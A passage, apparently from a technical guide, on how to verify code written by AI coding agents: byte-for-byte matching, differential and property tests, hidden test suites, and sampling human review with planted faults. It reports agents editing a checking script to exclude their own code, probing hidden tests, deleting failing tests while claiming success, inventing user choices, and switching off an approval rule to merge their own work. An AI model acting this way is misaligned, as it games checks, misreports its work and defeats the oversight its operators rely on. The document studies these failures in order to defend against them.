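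The team then introduced a strict definition. A script compiles each rebuilt function with the compiler the game's developers had used and compares the result with the original byte for byte. Memory addresses differ between the two programs, so the script checks what they refer to instead. After almost two more months, 99 per cent of the functions were present and 83 per cent matched. With the script's feedback, cheaper models that had previously produced very bad code could do useful work.

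The agents immediately tried to get round the script. They inserted low-level machine instructions in place of source code and repeatedly edited the script to exclude their own functions. The team banned the machine instructions. It also had the automatic checks calculate the script's hash and compare it with a copy stored as a GitHub secret. After that, the agents could not change the script unnoticed unless they could also edit the workflow that made the comparison.

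A byte-for-byte match is stronger than any number of test cases because identical machine code treats every input the same way. A port like Bun's can't use this check, since a Rust compiler will not reproduce a Zig compiler's output. Byte matching also left 16 per cent of the game's functions without proof. Heumann believes these functions behave correctly, but the team would have to run them against the originals to find out.

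A match also doesn't show that the code is well written. Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, was already using matching machine code as his criterion in 2025. As quoted by Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, he also wants code that a programmer could plausibly have written when the game was made. In Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*, the creator of a site that ranked decompilation projects complains that unguided use of AI produces matches that fail this standard.

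A close match proves much less than an exact one. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes how the security company Intezer had agents rebuild a piece of malware. A comparison tool rated the copy 92.8 per cent similar to the original. The researchers called this "a statement about shape" and checked the behaviour separately. That check was important because a plus sign in place of a minus sign can break a function while hardly changing its similarity score.

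### How to compare an old and a new program

A differential test gives the same input to the reference implementation and the new program and compares the results. Suppose the invoice company has corrected its rounding, so that half cents move away from zero, and now wants an agent to rewrite the billing program in another language. The verifier can then proceed as follows:

1. Draw a set of invoices, some generated at random and some from production records.
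2. Give both programs the same starting state, including the customer database, tax rate, next invoice number and date.
3. Run each program on its own machine with the same invoice.
4. Remove differences that do not matter, such as extra spaces.
5. Compare the printed invoices and the side effects, such as database entries and emails.
6. Reduce each mismatch to the smallest invoice that still causes it.
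7. Look up the mismatch in a list of approved differences, and fail the new program if it is not there.

Without the second step, one program might print invoice number 1,001 and the other 1,002, and the team would have to sort through thousands of harmless mismatches. The programs need separate machines because the new program could otherwise call the old one and return its answers. Codex did something similar in *SpecBench* when it used an established compiler to fill its table.

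Tests should check side effects as carefully as output. A new billing program may print a correct invoice but enter it in the accounts twice. For some side effects, such as memory use, a test should set a limit rather than require an exact match. After building the same project 2,000 times, the old version of Bun was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609, so a test that required equal memory use would have rejected an improvement.

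In the sixth step, the verifier removes part of the invoice and runs both programs again. If their results still differ, it leaves that part out. Otherwise it puts the part back and tries removing another. An invoice with 40 lines may shrink to a single refund of €2.50, for which the old program gives a tax of −13 cents and the new one −12. The smaller invoice is easier to understand and makes a good permanent test.

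Osmani recommends keeping a list of approved differences for cases where the new program should behave differently. Bun's Rust version needs one because it fixes 128 reproducible bugs in the last Zig release. The agent can propose entries but should not be able to add them. Each entry should specify the inputs it covers and the new result, since an entry that only allowed amounts to differ by one cent would hide the wrong refund. The agent should also be unable to change the rules for removing irrelevant differences, because a rule to ignore the tax would have the same effect as excluding a function from Heumann's script.

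A differential test cannot find a fault that both programs share. If the company had ported its earlier program, which refunded 12 cents on a charge of 13, a faithful copy would have done the same, and the results would have agreed however many invoices the verifier drew. In Bun's port, the agents copied a mistake of this kind from the Zig code, which had an error at the very end of its list of file names. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version did not check the limits of such lists and would have written past the end, while the Rust version stopped with an error. The mistake was discovered only because the temporary value in the Rust code had made the list much shorter.

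### How many cases to draw

Suppose a fault affects a share p of the inputs that a verifier might draw. One random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding the fault is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the invoice example, the agent's new program might add half a cent and round down, which gives the wrong tax only for refunds with an exact half cent. At a tax rate of 5 per cent, one in 20 whole-cent prices has such a tax. If all invoices have one line, their prices are random and 2 per cent of them are refunds, then p = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. With 3,000 invoices, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault:

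| Share of inputs affected | Chance of detection with 3,000 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | about 300,000 |

As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p random draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects a share p of cases. Conversely, if 3,000 randomly drawn invoices produce no mismatch, the share of faulty results is probably below 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. A company that sends a million invoices a year could still send up to 1,000 wrong ones.

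The formula doesn't apply to Bun's 1.4 million checks, because people chose those cases and many of them test nearly the same thing. It can also give misleading results for production records that are nearly identical. For example, 3,000 invoices from ten customers who buy the same subscription every month provide little more information than ten invoices.

The value of p also depends on where the inputs come from. If every price in the company's shop ends in 99 cents, the tax on a single item never includes an exact half cent. A sample of the shop's records could not expose the refund fault, while random prices would expose it quickly. But real records contain combinations that a random generator may never produce, such as a refund in a year when the tax rate changed, so it is usually worth using both.

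Faults that need a rare, structured input are the hardest to find by chance. Bun's UTF-16 crash required a file that began with a particular two-byte mark, followed by an odd number of bytes. Two random bytes form that mark once in 65,536 tries, and half of all files have an odd length, so a random file has a 1 in 131,072 chance of triggering the crash. With 3,000 random files, the chance of finding it is about 2 per cent. If the generator puts the mark at the start of every file, each file has a one in two chance of triggering the crash, and ten files are enough for a 99.9 per cent chance of finding it.

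Improving the generator can therefore help far more than running it longer, and some faults cannot be found without doing so. A generator that never creates a project with more than 1,000 files will never reach Bun's limit of 270,272 file names, however long it runs. Fuzzers that keep inputs which reach new code can discover some structures on their own, but a person still has to think of testing very large projects.

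### Property tests when there is no old program

Most software that agents write is new, so no earlier program can supply the expected outputs. A property test instead generates many inputs and checks a rule that must hold for all of them. Osmani gives several common kinds of rule. Decoding an encoded message should return the original, an account balance should never become negative, and repeating an action, as in a retry, should have no further effect.

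Three rules are enough to test the invoice company's rounding function:

- A refund cancels the charge, so r(−x) = −r(x).
- Rounding changes the tax by no more than half a cent, so |r(x) − x| ≤ ½.
- A positive half cent goes up, so r(k + ½) = k + 1 for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

| Rounding function | Refund rule | Half-cent limit | Half cents go up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns 0 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
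| Adds half a cent and rounds down | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Rounds halves to the nearest even number | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Rounds halves away from zero | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each of these rules alone would accept at least two of the four functions. The first two together would still accept the company's original faulty program. Only all three together leave a single possible function. Such a complete set of rules is rarely possible for larger programs, so property tests usually work best alongside ordinary examples.

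The agent can safely read the rules, because they state what the program has to do and contain no answers to copy. It should not control the generator, or it could leave refunds out of the inputs. It also should not know the seed, the number that determines the generator's random choices. The verifier can pick a new seed after the agent submits its work and record it so that anyone can repeat the run.

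### Why hidden tests wear out

Any hidden test, including StrongDM's holdout scenarios, becomes less useful each time the agent learns its result. The idea comes from statistics, where Dwork, Feldman and colleagues addressed the same problem in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015) for analysts who repeatedly check hypotheses against one held-out dataset.

Their remedy was to release as little information as possible. The analyst first gets a result from the ordinary data. If the held-out data give roughly the same result, the analyst learns nothing more. If not, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. The analyst can then use the same held-out data to answer far more questions. This method is less suitable for a merge gate, where noise could turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Drawing new cases is also simpler if a computer can generate them.

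Suppose the company keeps 3,000 hidden invoices, and three of them expose the faulty refund. The company tells the agent which three failed. The agent adds a special case for each, perhaps because it misunderstands the problem, and resubmits the program. All 3,000 invoices now pass, although almost every other refund with a half cent is still wrong. A new set of 3,000 invoices would again have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

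Returning only "pass" or "fail" reveals less, but a faulty program can still get through if the agent is allowed enough attempts. A program with this fault has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random invoices. If the agent submits 20 programs, each with a different fault of the same size, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Drawing new invoices for every attempt doesn't lower that figure, because the programs pass by luck and not because the agent has learned from earlier attempts. The company has to limit the number of attempts or draw more invoices for each. With at most three attempts, about 4,100 invoices each time would keep the total risk of accepting a faulty program at 5 per cent.

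Cheating rose slightly with feedback in *ImpossibleBench*, and GPT-5.6 Sol probed METR's hidden suite. Both findings suggest that coding agents use information from test results. Neither shows how quickly a hidden suite becomes less useful as agents receive its results. The longer searches in *SpecBench* do not show this either, because agents never received the hidden results. A direct experiment would return the results of one hidden suite over many rounds and also test each version of the program on new cases.

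A byte-for-byte comparison doesn't lose its value in this way. Heumann's agents could read every result, but their source code still had to reproduce the whole function to match. Bun's test suite is at the other extreme. The agents kept working until every test passed, so a score of 100 per cent gave little evidence of how the code would handle inputs outside the suite.

### Using each hidden case once

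A team can avoid most of this wear by never using the same hidden cases for two verdicts. For the invoice program, the procedure could be:

1. The agent works with a visible suite, which it can run as often as it likes but cannot change.
2. When it submits a version, the verifier runs the visible suite and then draws 4,100 new invoices.
3. If the new program disagrees with the old one, the verifier returns a few reduced examples and adds them to the visible suite.
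4. The other invoices from that draw may help people investigate the fault, but they do not count towards another verdict.
5. The next submission gets a new draw. After the third failure, the work goes to a person.

The agent gets useful feedback, and the verdict still comes from cases that could not have influenced the work. The used cases remain valuable as regression tests, which catch old faults that return. They may eventually make the visible suite too slow, so the team should keep one reduced example of each fault rather than every invoice that revealed it.

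Hand-written scenarios, such as StrongDM's, are harder to replace. A team that starts with 60 unused scenarios and uses 20 for each verdict has to write more after three verdicts. The team could save its scenarios for releases and use generated cases for everyday changes. Changing the names and amounts in an old scenario takes less work than writing a new one, but an agent that has learned what the scenario tests will probably pass the new version too.

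New cases also have the same gaps as whatever produces them. If the generator never creates a refund, every draw will miss the refund fault, no matter how often the team changes the seed. When a customer reports a fault that the draws missed, the team should add that case to the visible suite and also change the generator so that later draws include many cases like it.

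## Human review of a sample of accepted changes

Testing with generated invoices can expose a wrong refund, but it can't show whether a new function belongs in the program or will make sense to the next programmer. A person who reads the change can judge both. However, agents now produce more changes than many teams can read closely, so a team has to decide which ones people should read and what it can conclude about the rest.

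### Patches that passed the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026, METR compared SWE-bench Verified's test results with the judgments of four active project maintainers. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the test runner pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests, and the other 31 were the rejected patches from the side check described earlier.

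The maintainers worked on GitHub much as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or ask for changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready.

Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same patch, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that their projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68 per cent of them. If maintainers turn down a third of the patches that their own projects once accepted, some of their objections to the models' patches must also be a matter of taste or circumstance. METR corrected for this by dividing:

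adjusted merge rate = share of a model's patches that maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

Suppose a model attempts 100 issues. Seventy of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers would merge 34 of those. METR counts the 30 that failed the tests as rejected. The gap between the test score and the merge rate is 70 − 34 = 36 points. The adjustment raises the merge rate to 34 ÷ 0.68 = 50 per cent. The test score stays at 70 per cent because every human patch passes the tests, so the gap narrows to 20 points.

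The adjustment reduced the average gap across the five models from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. It is also based on only 47 human patches, so the true acceptance rate for human patches could be anywhere from about 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted rate in the example between 43 and 63 per cent. METR's confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. The adjustment also corrects only for false rejections. The maintainers may have accepted faulty patches without noticing, and a larger sample of good human patches would not detect this.

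### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because the patches did not properly fix the issue, broke other code, or worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker in code quality than the Anthropic models.

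A patch that fixes the issue in clumsy code is a false acceptance only if the acceptance criteria include the project's conventions. But poor style cannot explain the whole gap. METR also counted a patch as successful if a maintainer thought it was more than 80 per cent of the way to being ready, a standard that about 85 per cent of the human patches met. The models' scores still fell by about half by this standard.

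The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed changes for Sphinx and one for pytest, so it's unclear whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's strictness. A team that reviews its own agents' work will have the same problem unless two people judge some of the same changes.

Unlike human contributors, the models in the study could not revise a patch after criticism, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of producing a patch worth merging. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, as they normally could, and knew only that the patches had passed some tests. But METR also removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which helped the models.

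The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and its successors may do better. METR found weak signs that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. Among only the models that led the field when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so the study provides little evidence about whether the gap will close.

### More pull requests than people can read

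A person reading every change could catch the many patches that pass tests but that a maintainer would send back. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

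Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI was probably not responsible for all of that increase. He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold rise to AI in their main estimate, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

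The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
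| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The record doesn't show whether reviewers read those changes carefully before approving them.

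This was one company, with unlimited access to AI tools and strong encouragement to use them, but reviewers elsewhere are also under pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year, and that the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

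### What flat merge and revert rates can show

The company that He and colleagues studied had no obvious drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which the researchers call essentially flat. The share of reverts, pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature.

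These figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse. If a third of the new code had failed as soon as customers used it, the company would surely have reverted more of it. But a steady merge rate means little when the standard for merging has changed, and by the end of the study people were commenting on only about a fifth of the pull requests.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but they reveal only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reverting the change. In the invoice example, a refund that is one cent short could go unnoticed for months. When a customer complained, a programmer would probably correct the rounding in a new pull request rather than revert the old one, so the revert rate would not include the fault.

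The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays the same or falls. The researchers estimate that adopting AI and using it at the level of April 2026 raised a developer's reverts to 1.4 times the earlier number and all of the developer's pull requests to 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell. They conclude that they cannot rule out more defects, more incidents or code that is harder to maintain. A company can look for such faults directly by having people read some of the changes that passed.

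### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the invoice company now merges 1,000 agent-written changes a month. Reviewers read 60 of them, chosen at random, and find no serious fault. If a share p of all the changes is faulty, the chance that 60 random ones are all sound is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.87%

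The company can therefore say that the fault rate is probably below about 4.9 per cent, which still allows for nearly 50 faulty changes in the month's 1,000. The calculation is the same as for the 3,000 random invoices, but the bound is much looser because people can read far fewer changes than a computer can run invoices.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious fault they read. If they catch only a share c of these faults, the sample puts a limit on c × p, the rate of faults they would catch, and the bound on p becomes 4.87% ÷ c. If reviewers catch half of the faults, the same clean sample gives a bound of about 9.7 per cent.

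A company may be more interested in its chance of finding at least one bad change. If 10 of the 1,000 are bad, the results are:

| Changes read | Chance that the sample includes a bad one | Chance of noticing one if reviewers catch half | Bad changes left unread, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 22% | 9.5 |
| 200 | 89% | 65% | 8 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 94% | 5 |

By reading a sample of 200 changes, the company is therefore quite likely to discover that something is wrong, but on average it will leave eight of the ten bad changes unread. If it reads half of all the changes, it will almost certainly discover the problem but still leave an average of five bad changes unread.

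### How often agents misreport their work

The sample a team needs depends on how common the problem is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives rates for one kind of problem, based on about 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for real work. A session is the full record of one conversation, including the agent's commands and their output. The research institute Transluce, where Zhang works, took the sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from its own staff's use of agents.

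Zhang's team looked for overselling, where the agent's messages would give a reasonable user a better impression of the work than the evidence in the session supports. In one session, an agent removed a failing test and then reported that it had converted the integration tests. In another, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each and saved these choices as the user's decisions.

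Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions against written rules, which the team had refined by reading flagged sessions and having GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the most serious verdicts. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant, such as inventing test results, or had serious consequences, such as deploying untested code.

The summary at the top of the report gives a rate of around 2 per cent, but that describes only the public sessions. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8 per cent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 per cent of 3,627 Transluce sessions. The difference has a large effect on the sample size:

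| Share of sessions with severe overselling | Random sessions needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1.8% (SWE-chat) | 165 |
| about 1.1% (both sources together) | about 280 |
| 0.1% (Transluce) | about 3,000 |

A team whose agents behave like those in SWE-chat would need to read about 165 sessions, which is feasible over a few weeks. If its agents behave like Transluce's, it is unlikely to find a case by reading sessions at random. The team won't know beforehand which rate applies, so the first few samples mainly help it find out.

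Readers may also miss a severe case that is in the sample. If 1.8 per cent of sessions are severe and readers notice half of those, they need to read about 330 sessions for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. The rates may also be too low. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the judge had trouble with lies by omission, because proving that an agent never ran a required review means checking the whole session. The judge also saw only the session and not the full code, so it could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

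The team measured a related behaviour, monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or avoids a check on its work without permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9 per cent of the SWE-chat sessions, but almost half came from a single user, whose projects had unusually explicit review rules. For most other users, the rate was therefore probably nearer 1 per cent. A company with several teams should sample changes from all of them, since one team's habits could produce most of the cases.

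### Choosing which changes people read

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults, so it makes sense to read the riskiest changes in full. Meta gives every change a risk score, a model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause an incident. In an example from Adams and colleagues, flagging 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents.

If the invoice company had a score that good, the 100 riskiest of its 1,000 changes would include about six of the ten bad ones, compared with about one in a random 100. The 900 changes ranked less risky would still contain about four bad ones that look harmless, such as an error in a rounding function in a folder of shared tools. A random sample of those 900 is the only part of the review that can show how many faults the score misses.

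Meta's results show why that sample is needed. Its RADAR system combines the risk score with automatic checks and a reviewing model, and merges some changes without waiting for a person. Changes that RADAR reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. But RADAR is meant for changes that look safe, which should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them, so the comparison does not show that automatic review catches as many problems as human review would.

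For the invoice company, a monthly procedure could look like this:

1. A person reviews every high-risk change before it is merged. The company defines high risk by what the change touches, for example tax, refunds, payments, logins, the tests or the merge gate.
2. The merge gate decides on the other changes as before.
3. After the agent has submitted its work and the gate has accepted it, a separate service draws 60 of the other changes at random.
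4. The service mixes in some changes with planted faults and some that are known to be sound.
5. Reviewers read the sampled changes without knowing which are planted. They record any serious fault, with evidence such as an input that produces the wrong result.
6. The company reports the number of faults, the share of planted faults that the reviewers caught, and the resulting bound.

The risk category should not depend on how the agent describes its work. In the sessions Zhang's team read, agents often justified skipping a check by calling the change small or well defined. It is harder for an agent to misrepresent which files it changed, although a harmless-looking file can also affect the invoices.

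Drawing the sample after submission prevents the agent, or a programmer who relies on it, from taking special care with the changes that people will read. The service should draw from the history of the main version instead of the list of reviewed pull requests, because that list would leave out changes merged without proper approval. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent that switched off a project's rule requiring approval, merged its own work and then switched the rule back on.

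Every sampled change also needs a review result. If busy reviewers skip the eight longest changes in a sample of 60, the remaining 52 are no longer a random sample, and the skipped ones may well be the worst. The company should treat those changes as unresolved until somebody has read them. Reviewers can use the agent's evidence, as they do at Abnormal AI, but they should also read the sampled code and run the program themselves, because the sample is meant to find problems that the usual checks miss.

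### Measuring the reviewers with planted faults

The bound on the fault rate depends heavily on c, the share of faults that reviewers catch. Ordinary review does not reveal c, because when a reviewer reports no faults, the code may be good or the reviewer may have missed them. The company can estimate c by planting faults, since it knows which ones the reviewers should find.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of this sort, although its reviewers were language models. The researchers planted 65 defects in scientific code and prepared 69 control changes without planted defects. Each reviewing model caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached review, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The models that caught the most defects also rejected the most controls, so the catch rate alone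 would have overstated how well the strictest reviewers performed.

Two details of that test would also be useful with human reviewers. The researchers had a model compare the stated reason for each rejection with the planted defect, since a reviewer might reject a bad change for an irrelevant reason. In the set-up they chose, the two matched in 44 of 46 rejections. Most objections to the control changes were about real weaknesses, so a company should look into such objections before counting them as errors.

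A small number of planted faults gives a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers find 10 of 20, the estimate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. For a clean sample of 60, the upper bound on the fault rate could then be anywhere from 6.7 to 18 per cent. If reviewers find 50 of 100, the range for that bound narrows to about 8 to 12 per cent. The company could reach 100 planted faults by planting eight or nine a month for a year, provided its reviewers and the kinds of fault stay much the same.

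The kinds of fault planted matter at least as much as the number. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a small experiment with five functions per test, Claude found every textbook mistake, such as an error in the rule for leap years, in every run. When the faults depended on knowledge of a particular field, detection ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. This suggests that a company that plants only simple errors, such as missing minus signs, will learn little about whether its reviewers would notice a breach of the tax rules. Faults that once reached customers are better ones to plant, because they resemble what the checks miss.

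A planted fault could also reach customers, so the service should put planted faults in unmergeable copies of real changes. Reviewers may read more carefully when they know that a tenth of the changes contain a planted fault, in which case the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate in ordinary work.

### What a discovered fault should trigger

A sample protects customers only if the company acts on what reviewers find. The company should decide how to act before it draws the sample, because afterwards there will be pressure to call any fault an exception. Meta has one such rule for agents that engineers give preset instructions for routine jobs, such as removing unused code. According to Adams and colleagues, changes from a given set of instructions can skip human review only if that set has caused no production incident in the past 60 days and has low rates of reverts and human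 rejections. Meta permanently bars some sets that have caused incidents.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose stricter consequences for AI laboratories. Auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the laboratory would pause every release that depended on the work until they had filled the gap in their understanding. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Auditors could drop work they had chosen themselves, but not work drawn at random.

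The proposal is untested, and it examines what people understand instead of whether the code works. A company that sells invoice software may find some of it excessive. But the escalating response carries over well, and the company could adopt a version with three steps:

- For any serious fault, it corrects the change, adds a test, and searches for the same mistake in other changes by the same agent or with the same instructions.
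- If a sample of 60 contains two serious faults, people read all the unread changes of the same type from that month.
- If the next sample also contains two, the merge gate stops accepting that type of change without human approval until the company has found the cause.

The thresholds depend on how much harm a fault could cause. For a program that controls access to patient records, one fault should probably be enough to stop automatic acceptance.

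The definition of a serious fault needs as much care as the thresholds. METR's maintainers asked for changes to about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. If every request for changes counted as a fault, almost every sample of 60 would trigger the strictest response, and the company would soon ignore the rule. A narrower definition, such as a breach of the written acceptance criteria that a second person can reproduce, would avoid most false alarms. The company can still record complaints about style and use them to improve the agent's instructions.

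The review also has to count every sample, including the bad ones. If 5 per cent of changes are faulty, a random sample of 60 will contain no faulty changes about 5 per cent of the time. Over 12 monthly samples, the chance of at least one such result is about 43 per cent. A manager who reported only the best month, or who drew a new sample after each bad one, could make a poor process look safe without misreporting any individual result.

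### Why the unread changes remain unchecked

Suppose reviewers check a random sample of 60 of the month's 1,000 accepted changes and find that 3 have serious faults. The best estimate is that 5 per cent of all the changes, or 50, have serious faults. The company can correct the 3 it found, but about 47 others are probably still in the program, and the sample does not show which ones they are. If the reviewers catch only half of the faults in the changes they read, the estimate doubles to about 100.

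A clean sample supports a statement about the process, such as "fewer than one change in 20 is faulty", but it doesn't show that a particular unread change is sound. If an unread change contains a faulty refund function, that function will pay customers too little even if 60 other changes in the same batch are good.

The estimate also applies only to the changes from which the company drew the sample. If the company switches to a new model the next month, or starts using agents for payments as well as invoices, the old rate may no longer hold. It can combine several months' samples into a tighter bound only while the agents, instructions and type of work stay roughly the same. Developers replace their models so often that this may last no more than a few months.

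Sampling is therefore best suited to decisions about the process, such as whether the merge gate is strict enough or whether a type of change still needs human review. The company has to check every change in which a single fault would be unacceptable.
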